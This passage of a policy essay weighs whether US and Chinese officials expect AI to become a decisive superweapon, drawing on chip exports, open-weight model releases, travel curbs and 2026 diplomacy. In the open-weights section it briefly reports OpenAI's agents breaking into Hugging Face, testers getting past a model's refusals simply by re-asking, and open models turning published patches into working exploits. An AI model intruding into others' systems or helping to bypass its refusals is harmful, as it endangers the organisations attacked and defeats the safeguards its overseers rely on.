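For three years, chip sales give China more computing power than it would have without them, but from the fourth year they leave it with less. Ending sales earlier would not remove the chips already delivered, which keep working for years. An official who expected a superweapon in the late 2030s could therefore favour sales, but for one who expected it by 2028, selling would give China more computing power at the most dangerous time.

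Such an official might still sell China some chips to get Chinese materials if American weapons factories could not run without them. China processes most of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in missiles, aircraft and electric motors, and it restricted exports of them in 2025. CNA notes that the permission to sell H200s followed trade negotiations.

The way the administration defended and carried out the policy fits a commercial motive better. Trump justified it by citing American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The dependence strategy was also in trouble from the start, because Beijing could see the danger of dependence too. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, notes that by the day Commerce announced the new rule, David Sacks,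 then Trump's AI adviser, had said that China was "rejecting" the H200. Commerce went ahead anyway, which suggests that the revenue mattered at least as much as the strategy. Allowing the sales is therefore fairly strong evidence that the officials behind the decision did not expect a decisive contest within a few years, though it is weaker evidence of what they expect later.

### The November rule

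On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence before supplying advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. A seller that cannot find out who the data centre's customers are must assume it needs a licence. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials fear smugglers will divert them, with an exception for American companies that report what they ship.

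The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold for a large amount is equivalent to about 750 H200s. That is little more than a third of the number of chips DeepSeek needed for V3, so the limit would affect anyone who wanted to train a serious model. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong were 800 times the threshold. A Chinese company could therefore have bought far more chips with Washington's approval than it may now rent abroad without a licence.

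The rule is the best evidence among these policies that some officials fear what Chinese laboratories could build. It aims to undermine Chinese companies' ability to use American chips "to train advanced SI models", whether or not those companies work for the army (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It exempts data centres that only run recommendation systems for shops and social media, which fits a worry about frontier models better than a wish merely to hurt Chinese competitors.

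But the rule may cost the United States little. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, or 10% to 14% of the current annual rate. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the chips. The bureau will also consider licence applications case by case rather than refuse them. The rule formally abolishes the Biden administration's controls on exporting model weights, which the Trump administration had never enforced.

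The timing allows other explanations for the rule. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the leading advocate of sales to China, had resigned days earlier amid questions about Megaspeed, a customer suspected of passing chips to China. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen three days after the announcement, so the rule could also have served as leverage. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures.

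The rule also shows a division within the government. According to the bureau, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, although the Commerce Department is responsible for chip exports. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had said that nothing else would matter, was therefore pushing for stricter controls, while Commerce had been hurrying to approve sales. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) reports that he told CNBC several agencies, including his own, had wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of suspected smugglers. Senator Maria Cantwell demanded to know why Commerce had not acted on a classified warning about the company in May. Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and said that relations with China were good and that he understood both sides.

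## Why may American developers still release open weights?

The November rule limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad, but no American rule stops Meta or Nvidia from giving those companies a finished model. Washington can halt chip deliveries at any time, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Revenue cannot explain why the government allows these releases, because it takes a share of Nvidia's H200 sales to China but earns nothing when Meta gives a model away. If officials expected AI to become a superweapon, we would expect them to at least try to stop American companies from publishing their most capable models.

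### The policy since 2023

Meta began sharing its Llama models with researchers in early 2023, and from that July it let almost anyone who accepted its licence download them. President Biden then ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks of open weights. In July 2024 the department advised against restricting them for the time being, because it had too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor open models and be ready to act. This advice is consistent with doubting that AI is a superweapon, but also with believing that it could become one in some years. The Biden administration's rule on exporting weights, issued in January 2025, also exempted open models.

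The Trump administration went further in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race". The plan left the choice between open and closed release to each developer and promised a supportive environment for open models. It argued that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become worldwide standards in some areas of business and research, which is the logic of a platform race rather than an arms race.

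Two weeks later OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before releasing them, it trained copies on biology and hacking tasks to see how dangerous an attacker could make them, and concluded that they stayed below the level it calls "High". Nvidia and Meta released larger models in 2026. In December Amazon presented its first open-weight model, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026).

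### How far behind the open models are

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, and GPT-5, which OpenAI began selling two days after releasing gpt-oss-120b, scored 150.0. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored 141.6, so the model OpenAI gave away scored about the same as one it had been selling six months earlier. These scores are uncertain by several points either way.

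| American open model | Released | How it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | July 2024 | Matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4 came out |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, against 150.0 for GPT-5 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 47.7 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 53.9 for the best Chinese open model |
| Meta's Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | 35 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 57 for Meta's own closed model, Muse Spark 1.2 |
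| Meta's Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | A version of Muse Spark 1.2, which was still closed in August |

The comparison for Llama comes from *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. The other scores come from *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) and *Muse Glimmer* (2026), both by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The company revises its index from time to time, so its scores are comparable only within a row.

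In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an estimate of about three months for October 2025. But most of the leading open models are Chinese, and American ones have usually been further behind. Public tests may also make the gap look smaller than it is, because developers can tune their models to those tests.

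The lag in hacking matters most for security. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks that they had to break into step by step. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and as well on the networks as one released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In October Epoch AI put the lag for GLM-5.2's successor at six to seven months.

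With Muse Spark Open, Meta greatly shortened the gap between its closed and open models. Meta published the weights on 15 October and described the model, which has 816 billion parameters (individual weights), as the most capable American open-weight model so far (Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026)). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Meta's flagship model from August. So a leading American company released the weights of its best model from two months earlier, and the government did not stop it.

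### The security debate

AISI points out that a developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up monitoring, filters and bans. Anyone who downloads the weights can often train away the model's refusals. AISI's testers had little need to do this with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It refused a few of the hacking tasks, and they got past those refusals by asking again.

Hostile states can use the models too. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work, although Meta's licence forbade military use. Meta replied that one outdated American model was irrelevant beside China's own investment in AI. Dario Amodei worries more that sufficiently capable open models could help people turn published information into biological weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings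 open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

Supporters of open weights argue that defenders need them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to defend itself. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that it chose an open model because closed ones restrict cybersecurity work. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot adapt that fast (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

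The lag between closed and open models limits the danger less than its length suggests. It is supposed to give defenders time to repair flaws first, but repairs can themselves help attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code that repairs a flaw before the update reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An open model only has to be good enough to exploit a flaw that somebody else has found, and many users install updates late.

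The most influential argument in Washington is probably that Chinese models would fill the gap if American developers stopped releasing open weights. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) discusses a House report on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. According to the report, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, though. UA.News cites Lowy Institute figures showing that American models received more than 90% of visits to American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025.

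This reply answers the fear of criminals better than the fear of a superweapon, because criminals can download a Chinese model if no American one exists. If American open models were better than anything China had, publishing them would give Chinese laboratories something they could not build. If the American models were worse, as they mostly have been, a ban would protect very little. An official could therefore oppose a ban today whatever he expected from AI, and change his mind once an American company proposed to publish the best model in the world.

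### What officials have done since mid-2026

On 4 August 2026, administration officials told company executives how the testing framework under Executive Order 14409 would work. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework asked only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities to submit them before release, and exempted American open models whatever their abilities. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the government might still review an open model later if the model made a breakthrough.

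The exemption makes little sense as a safety measure. The government can get a closed model withdrawn after release, as it did with Fable 5, but it can't recall an open one, so it has to find any danger beforehand. A framework based on danger would therefore test open models first. Officials may have thought that no open model came close to the threshold. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Even so, officials could easily have written the rule in terms of ability and let weak models pass.

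Other signals were mixed. In August, the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security that left out open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). Leicht wrote that month that officials were "flirting with restrictions on open source". He expected indirect restrictions, through tighter rules on what agencies may buy and pressure on the cloud companies that host the models. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*), so some companies evidently think that access is at risk.

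The restrictions that officials and members of Congress have discussed in public are nearly all about Chinese models:

- In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property by distilling American models.
- In November the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models (Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).
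- Two Republican committee chairs in the House asked the administration to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models. They also wanted American developers of open models to get more computing power, as HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington* reports.

These proposals stem from fears that American firms will come to depend on Chinese products, or that the products contain hidden flaws. Uren found the House report vague about the hidden flaws. None of the proposals would prevent China from getting American models, and the committee chairs want the government to help companies publish more of them.

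The White House told Reuters on 24 November that its "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support" for open weights. The president's conduct is stronger evidence of that support. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, and people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Trump and Vice President Vance had intervened, partly because they saw Huang as the protector of American open-weight models. They did this days after a scandal that included a woman suspected of spying for China. Roosevelt probably would not have intervened for a contractor on the grounds that the contractor would publish reactor designs.

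### Why companies give models away

Open models benefit Nvidia because they create customers for its chips beyond the few large laboratories that buy a great many of them. Nvidia published Nemotron's weights together with its training data and recipes, according to *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also wrote a letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights, which Microsoft and Palantir signed and Anthropic did not. Amazon could gain if people who adopt its open model run it on Amazon's cloud, though Wei Sun, an analyst quoted by UA.News, considers it uncertain whether this will bring lasting revenue.

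Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses less than OpenAI or Anthropic would by giving a model away. Doing so may also weaken those companies. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that once weights are public, any company with servers can sell access to the model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Anthropic and OpenAI make their money by selling access to closed models, which gives them a commercial reason for their doubts about open ones. Amodei's warnings may be right, but this commercial interest makes them less persuasive.

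Mark Zuckerberg also has a political argument. In August he wrote that a few companies or institutions should not control superintelligence, and that open models would prevent this. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports that he still wants to keep export controls on advanced chips, and thinks that falling behind in AI could be a larger security problem than the individual risks. Someone with these views could expect AI to be enormously powerful and still release it openly, because a superweapon is decisive only if one side alone has it. His releases are therefore weaker evidence that he doubts AI's power than they would be if he wanted only America to have it.

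### Who has closed their best models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed. Google publishes the smaller Gemma models, and OpenAI has published gpt-oss, but neither competes with the products that earn these companies money. The Manhattan Institute writes that the leading laboratories keep even older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. It proposes that Congress let laboratories cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law, provided they publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent tests.

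Meta closed its best model for a while. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first model without open weights, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that few people could use the model outside Meta's own products, "at least for the moment". Muse Spark was much better than Llama 4, so Meta may have wanted to keep a valuable product to itself after spending heavily on staff and chips.

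Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April but released a newer version with open weights in October. Meta gave the open model extra safety training and says that it passed release criteria based on the company's own safety framework (Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026)). If Meta had closed Muse Spark mainly because it feared what the model could do, it would hardly have released a stronger one six months later, unless it had learned in between that the danger was smaller. Competition is the likelier explanation for both decisions.

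### Disbelief or a danger line?

Officials might permit open release because they don't expect AI to become a superweapon at all, or because they think today's open models fall well short of one. Permitting it is strong evidence only against the belief that models like those on sale in 2026 are already superweapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials would permit the releases with probability 0.05 if they held that belief, 0.6 if they expected only later models to be superweapons, and 0.95 if they expected no superweapon. An observer who initially gave the first belief a 20% chance and the last an 80% chance would lower the first to about 1% after seeing the releases permitted. If the observer had instead given the second belief a 20% chance and the last an 80% chance, the second would fall only to about 14%.

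An official who expects AI to become a superweapon later may have a reason not to worry about open weights now. In the scenario that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, AI speeds up research tenfold. If open models still trailed by four months, that gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace, and publishing them would do little to reduce the leader's advantage. But once an open model could do the research itself, every rival that downloaded it could speed up its own research in the same way, so an official who expected this would have to stop the release beforehand.

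The 0.6 is the most debatable figure. A believer who thought current models harmless would still want to know when they became dangerous, and would not exempt open models from the only test designed to detect that. He might also worry that allowing open models now would make a later ban harder, because companies that had built businesses on them would fight it. An observer who finds these points convincing might lower the figure to 0.3, which would reduce the 14% to about 7%.

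A clearer test may come soon. Open models trail by six to seven months in hacking, which would put one with the abilities that made Anthropic withhold Mythos in April 2026 in October or November. AISI cautions that past lags don't predict whether open models will reproduce a jump that large. If an American company publishes such a model and the federal government allows it, officials will have permanently permitted what they ordered off the market in June, and they will no longer be able to say that open models are too weak to matter.

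## What does Beijing's conduct show about its beliefs?

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Beijing could stop their release far more easily than Washington could stop Meta's. China's government has no independent legislature to persuade and little to fear from courts or shareholders. So when its leaders do not intervene, it is usually by choice, whereas American officials may lack the legal power to act. It is harder to find out what China's leaders do, because the most interesting reports come from unnamed sources.

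### What the plans ask for

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched its "AI Plus" initiative. The main targets are for adoption, with the penetration rate of smart devices and AI agents meant to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, adopted in March 2026, has the same emphasis. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI in it. In the previous plan, officials treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, but they now want China to make its own chips and software and then use AI to raise productivity across industry. The head of the state planning agency expects AI-related industries to produce more than 10 trillion yuan (about $1.4 trillion) a year by 2030. GMF's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology. Arcesati, in *China's next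 five-year bet on AI*, thinks Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, but she also describes Beijing as betting on spreading AI through the economy.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AGI once, in a clause about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". The LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that this is less than half a sentence in 140 pages. According to AI Safety in China, no major national policy document had used the term since the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, briefly mentioned it in 2023. The translation is uncertain because the Chinese phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much less ambitious goal. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* reads "exploring" as a sign that Beijing doubts that building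 ever larger models is the only route to AGI.

A five-year plan is better evidence than a speech, because ministries and local officials base budgets on it. But the plan is public, and a government that feared provoking sabotage or a faster American programme would have reason to leave a secret project out. Janes reports that the plan also gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, including autonomous weapons, but armies want such weapons whether or not they expect one side to gain a decisive lead.

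### Staff who need permission to travel

In its treatment of AI researchers, the government looks more like a state guarding a weapon. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing advanced AI work at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, now needed official approval for any foreign trip. According to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the report as carried by the Straits Times, officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. China already had such limits for nuclear scientists.

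In September Beijing tightened the controls with new rules allowing exit bans on people considered a danger to China's industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) adds that officials plan to lengthen the list. Making relatives ask permission suggests the government fears people leaving for good, since a family left behind gives a traveller a reason to return.

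These limits have a real drawback, since ambitious engineers may emigrate early in their careers, before anyone puts them on a list. Yet the limits are only modest evidence that Beijing expects a superweapon, because it also restricts leading professors and the heads of state companies. Meta's pay offers alone would give it a reason to stop AI experts from leaving. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* quotes the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who finds it unsurprising that China wants to keep such people.

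The same fear of losing talent probably explains the Manus case. Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents, began in China and moved to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. Chinese regulators reviewed the deal, reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China during the review, and told Meta in April 2026 to undo the purchase. Beijing was showing other founders that they could not escape Chinese control by moving abroad. It was not protecting the weights of a frontier model, since Manus's product ran largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude.

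### Refusing American chips

Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips since at least 2025. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large companies to stop ordering one model designed for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips. President Trump later claimed that Beijing had refused the more powerful H200 because "they want to develop their own". He had an interest in blaming Beijing for weak sales, but the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong support his claim.

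It is possible to estimate what this refusal cost. An H200 can perform about 10^15 calculations a second, of which training might use a third. A training run of 10^26 calculations would therefore need

10^26 / (⅓ × 10^15) ≈ 3 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 39,000 chips for 90 days. The chips in Hong Kong could have carried out 15 such runs at once. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese models had used only about 2 × 10^25 calculations, a fifth of one such run.

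A leadership that expected a decisive contest by 2028 should have wanted the H200s. Refusing them makes more sense if Beijing expects a long competition and wants Chinese chipmakers to win customers. Chinese companies already held 41% of the domestic market for AI chips, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Even a government in a hurry might refuse some chips for fear of hidden surveillance functions or a sudden American cut-off, but it could have used H200s for training and kept them out of sensitive systems.

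China also wants to make the machines that make chips. The finest chip patterns require *extreme ultraviolet lithography*, which prints circuits on silicon with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and the Netherlands does not let it sell them to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year with the help of former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

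Reuters' sources compared this effort to the Manhattan Project, and the two share secrecy, state funding and a lack of early sales. However, advanced chips also go into phones, cars and missiles, so Beijing would want its own supply even if it had no interest in AGI. The chip effort shows that the state can work in secret on something it considers important enough.

| Conduct | Date | Evidence that it happened | Weight as a sign that Beijing expects a superweapon |
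|---|---|---|---|
| Travel approval for AI staff | May 2026 | Bloomberg, from unnamed sources | Modest; China restricts many other professions |
| Travel approval for some families | September 2026 | Bloomberg, from unnamed sources; published rules allow exit bans | Modest, and not independent of the limits on staff |
| Reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus | April 2026 | Strong; the companies and regulators acted openly | Weak; Manus did not depend on a frontier model of its own |
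| Refusal of most H200s | 2026 | Fairly strong; Trump's claim and unsold stock agree | Counts against expecting a decisive contest soon |
| Secret lithography project | Reported December 2025 | Reuters, from unnamed sources | Modest; advanced chips have many uses |

### The October export rules

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai) about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. The talks covered open weights and some unreleased models, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) links the talks to the models' growing hacking abilities and to Washington's action against Anthropic in June.

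The ministry published a draft on 16 October. It proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by an American law firm, explains that the outright bans would cover:

- AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or government systems;
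- models trained on what the state classes as "core data";
- powerful agents used in defence and other highly sensitive settings;
- certain systems for detecting deepfakes.

A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or design of a large model that took at least 10^26 calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on some measure. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model that met the first condition, but found four that met the second, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The third is vague enough to cover many more, because it could apply to a model that ranks highly on usage or safety alone.

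On paper, this is stricter than American policy, which no longer controls exports of model weights. But the draft has large exemptions. Foreigners may use any Chinese model over the internet without a licence, and technology that has already been published is not controlled. Companies that release a model openly could get an "automatic" licence, though the ministry has not published all the details. If the exemptions survive, a company may need real permission to sell its weights to one foreign buyer but only an automatic licence to release them to everyone, including the American military.

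That makes more sense as an attempt to stop foreigners from buying Chinese companies and their expertise than as an effort to guard a superweapon. The ministry put AI in the same draft as gene therapies and solar panels, and gave solar the harshest treatment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), solar firms would get none of the exemptions or easier licences offered for AI, and might also need permission to export equipment.

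The proposed ban on attack tools has a different motive. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson cited misuse against infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. A government would treat a dangerous tool this way, and the American reasons for restricting Fable 5 were similar.

The bans and licences were still proposals in early December, but since 16 October companies have had to register before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad. This gives officials a record of who is exporting what. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the list that came with a registration system.

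### What Beijing has let companies publish

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and the phone maker Xiaomi have all published the weights of large models. The state has encouraged this. Premier Li Qiang praised Chinese open-source models in his March 2026 report to the legislature and promised to support the developers around them. In his speech opening the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi Jinping urged countries to encourage open source.

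Beijing does not appear to have blocked any release so far. Six days after the ministry published its draft, a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their models for open release and foreign licensing. The account said AI companies could continue their commercial work "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registrations changed little in practice and mainly reassured companies that feared a ban.

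Companies have become more careful, however. Alibaba kept the weights of its newest Qwen model private, and Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the model's weights in August. The companies may be responding to private instructions, trying to avoid future ones, or reacting to events. The security firm CrowdStrike found in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep a valuable model to itself, as Meta did in April.

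Beijing could easily stop open releases, so its tolerance of them is fairly strong evidence that it does not regard today's models as superweapons. It is weaker evidence of how Beijing will regard later models. A country that is behind gains more from openness than a leader does, because free models win foreign users and make it harder for American companies to profit from closed ones. Beijing could therefore encourage open release now and plan to stop it once a Chinese laboratory takes the lead. The October draft would let officials do this by withdrawing the automatic licences, without writing a new law.

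### What the state spends

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in AI start-ups in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, a ratio of nearly 12 to 1. These figures leave out what large companies spend on their own data centres, and most of the money the Chinese state provides through investment funds, subsidies and cheap loans.

The omitted sums are large. In 2024 the government set up the third phase of its main semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in January 2025 it created a separate AI fund of 60 billion yuan. Both will spend over many years. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, with about 400 billion coming from the government.

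If that forecast was about right, the Chinese state spent roughly 0.3% of GDP on AI, close to the Manhattan Project's 0.4% in its peak year and several times the American government's share. But the comparison overstates China's ambition, because the money was spread across many ministries, provinces and cities rather than spent on one project. They paid for data centres that anyone can rent, and a local official may build one to meet a growth target.

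Total spending was also modest by American standards. At the top of the bank's range, it was 0.5% of Chinese GDP, while four American companies alone spent 1.3% of American GDP. But China can buy fewer advanced chips, so low spending is only weak evidence that its leaders expect little from AI.

### Talking to Washington

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, which the Americans called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Reuters reported that the Chinese statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", though Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term.

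Beijing's refusal to use the word is limited evidence of what it believes, because it gives up nothing by refusing. Its officials might doubt that superintelligence is coming, might not want to endorse an American slogan, or might prefer not to alarm anyone.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out plans for the talks on 10 November. The plans included evaluating advanced models before release, keeping humans in control and reporting serious incidents directly. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working.

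Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks so that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention superintelligence. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two agreed on minimum safety measures and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The Chinese account does not confirm any such agreement, and on the same day Trump spoke against global rules that might hold back AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

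The talks are weak evidence of what Beijing believes. Two governments that feared each other's superweapon would have reason to talk, as Washington and Moscow did about nuclear arms, but so would two governments worried about hackers. The country that is behind also has another reason to talk, because it gains more from a mutual slowdown. Beijing's conduct over chips is better evidence than its diplomacy. It objected to the American rule but did not cancel the meeting, and it was itself still keeping most H200s out of China.

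### Is China racing to AGI?

Scholars disagree about this partly because they mean different things by "China". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to AGI, and that Americans who assume it is may provoke such a race. Jeffrey Ding's reading of Chinese policy as an effort to spread the use of AI supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the evidence, as do the AI Plus targets.

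In a 2025 study of Wuhan, William Hannas and colleagues at CSET argued that China is in the race to AGI but taking a different path. They described state-backed work on AI that learns through robots, sensors and contact with the real economy. On their reading, Americans miss the race because they look only for huge language models. The five-year plan does give robotics and "embodied" AI a lot of space. But factories can use better robots even if they never lead to AGI, so Beijing's spending on them would look much the same whether or not it was racing to build AGI.

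Some Chinese company leaders are openly racing to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and that the final aim was superintelligence. Neither speaks for the government. Beijing benefits from their ambition whether or not it shares their forecast, just as Washington does with OpenAI and Anthropic. The key question is whether the state would give such companies most of the country's chips if it thought AGI was near. It has not publicly done so. Chinese companies compete with one another for scarce chips, and state-funded data centres serve many customers.

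### A programme nobody can see

The lithography laboratory's prototype had existed for most of a year before the press reported it. A secret AGI project could be similarly well hidden, especially if it consisted of a few hundred researchers rather than a large complex of factories.

The absence of visible signs is stronger evidence against a large secret Chinese AGI project than against a small one, because a large project is harder to hide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of such a project, and that if there were none, false rumours would still give outsiders apparent signs of one 5% of the time. If the project would be small and have a 70% chance of staying hidden, seeing no signs lowers the chance that it exists to only 16%, but if it would be very large and have a 20% chance of staying hidden, the chance drops to 5%.

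China's chip supply roughly limits what it could hide. A training run of 10^26 calculations needs 39,000 H200s, fewer than half of what Nvidia may have sold to China in a single quarter, so the state could in theory collect enough for one run. But it would have to take them from companies that are already short of chips, and those companies' customers, staff and suppliers might notice. Matching American laboratories would require many such runs, plus chips for the experiments between them.

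Observers can also look for gaps in published research, as Flerov did in 1942, but Chinese laboratories are still publishing papers and releasing models. If DeepSeek's best-known researchers stopped publishing while the company kept buying chips, that would be more worrying than the travel rules.

American officials may have intelligence that the public lacks. But in 2026 the Commerce Department hurried to approve H200 sales to China, which would have been odd if its officials had learned of a Chinese crash programme.

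## Can officials believe in a superweapon and not act on it?

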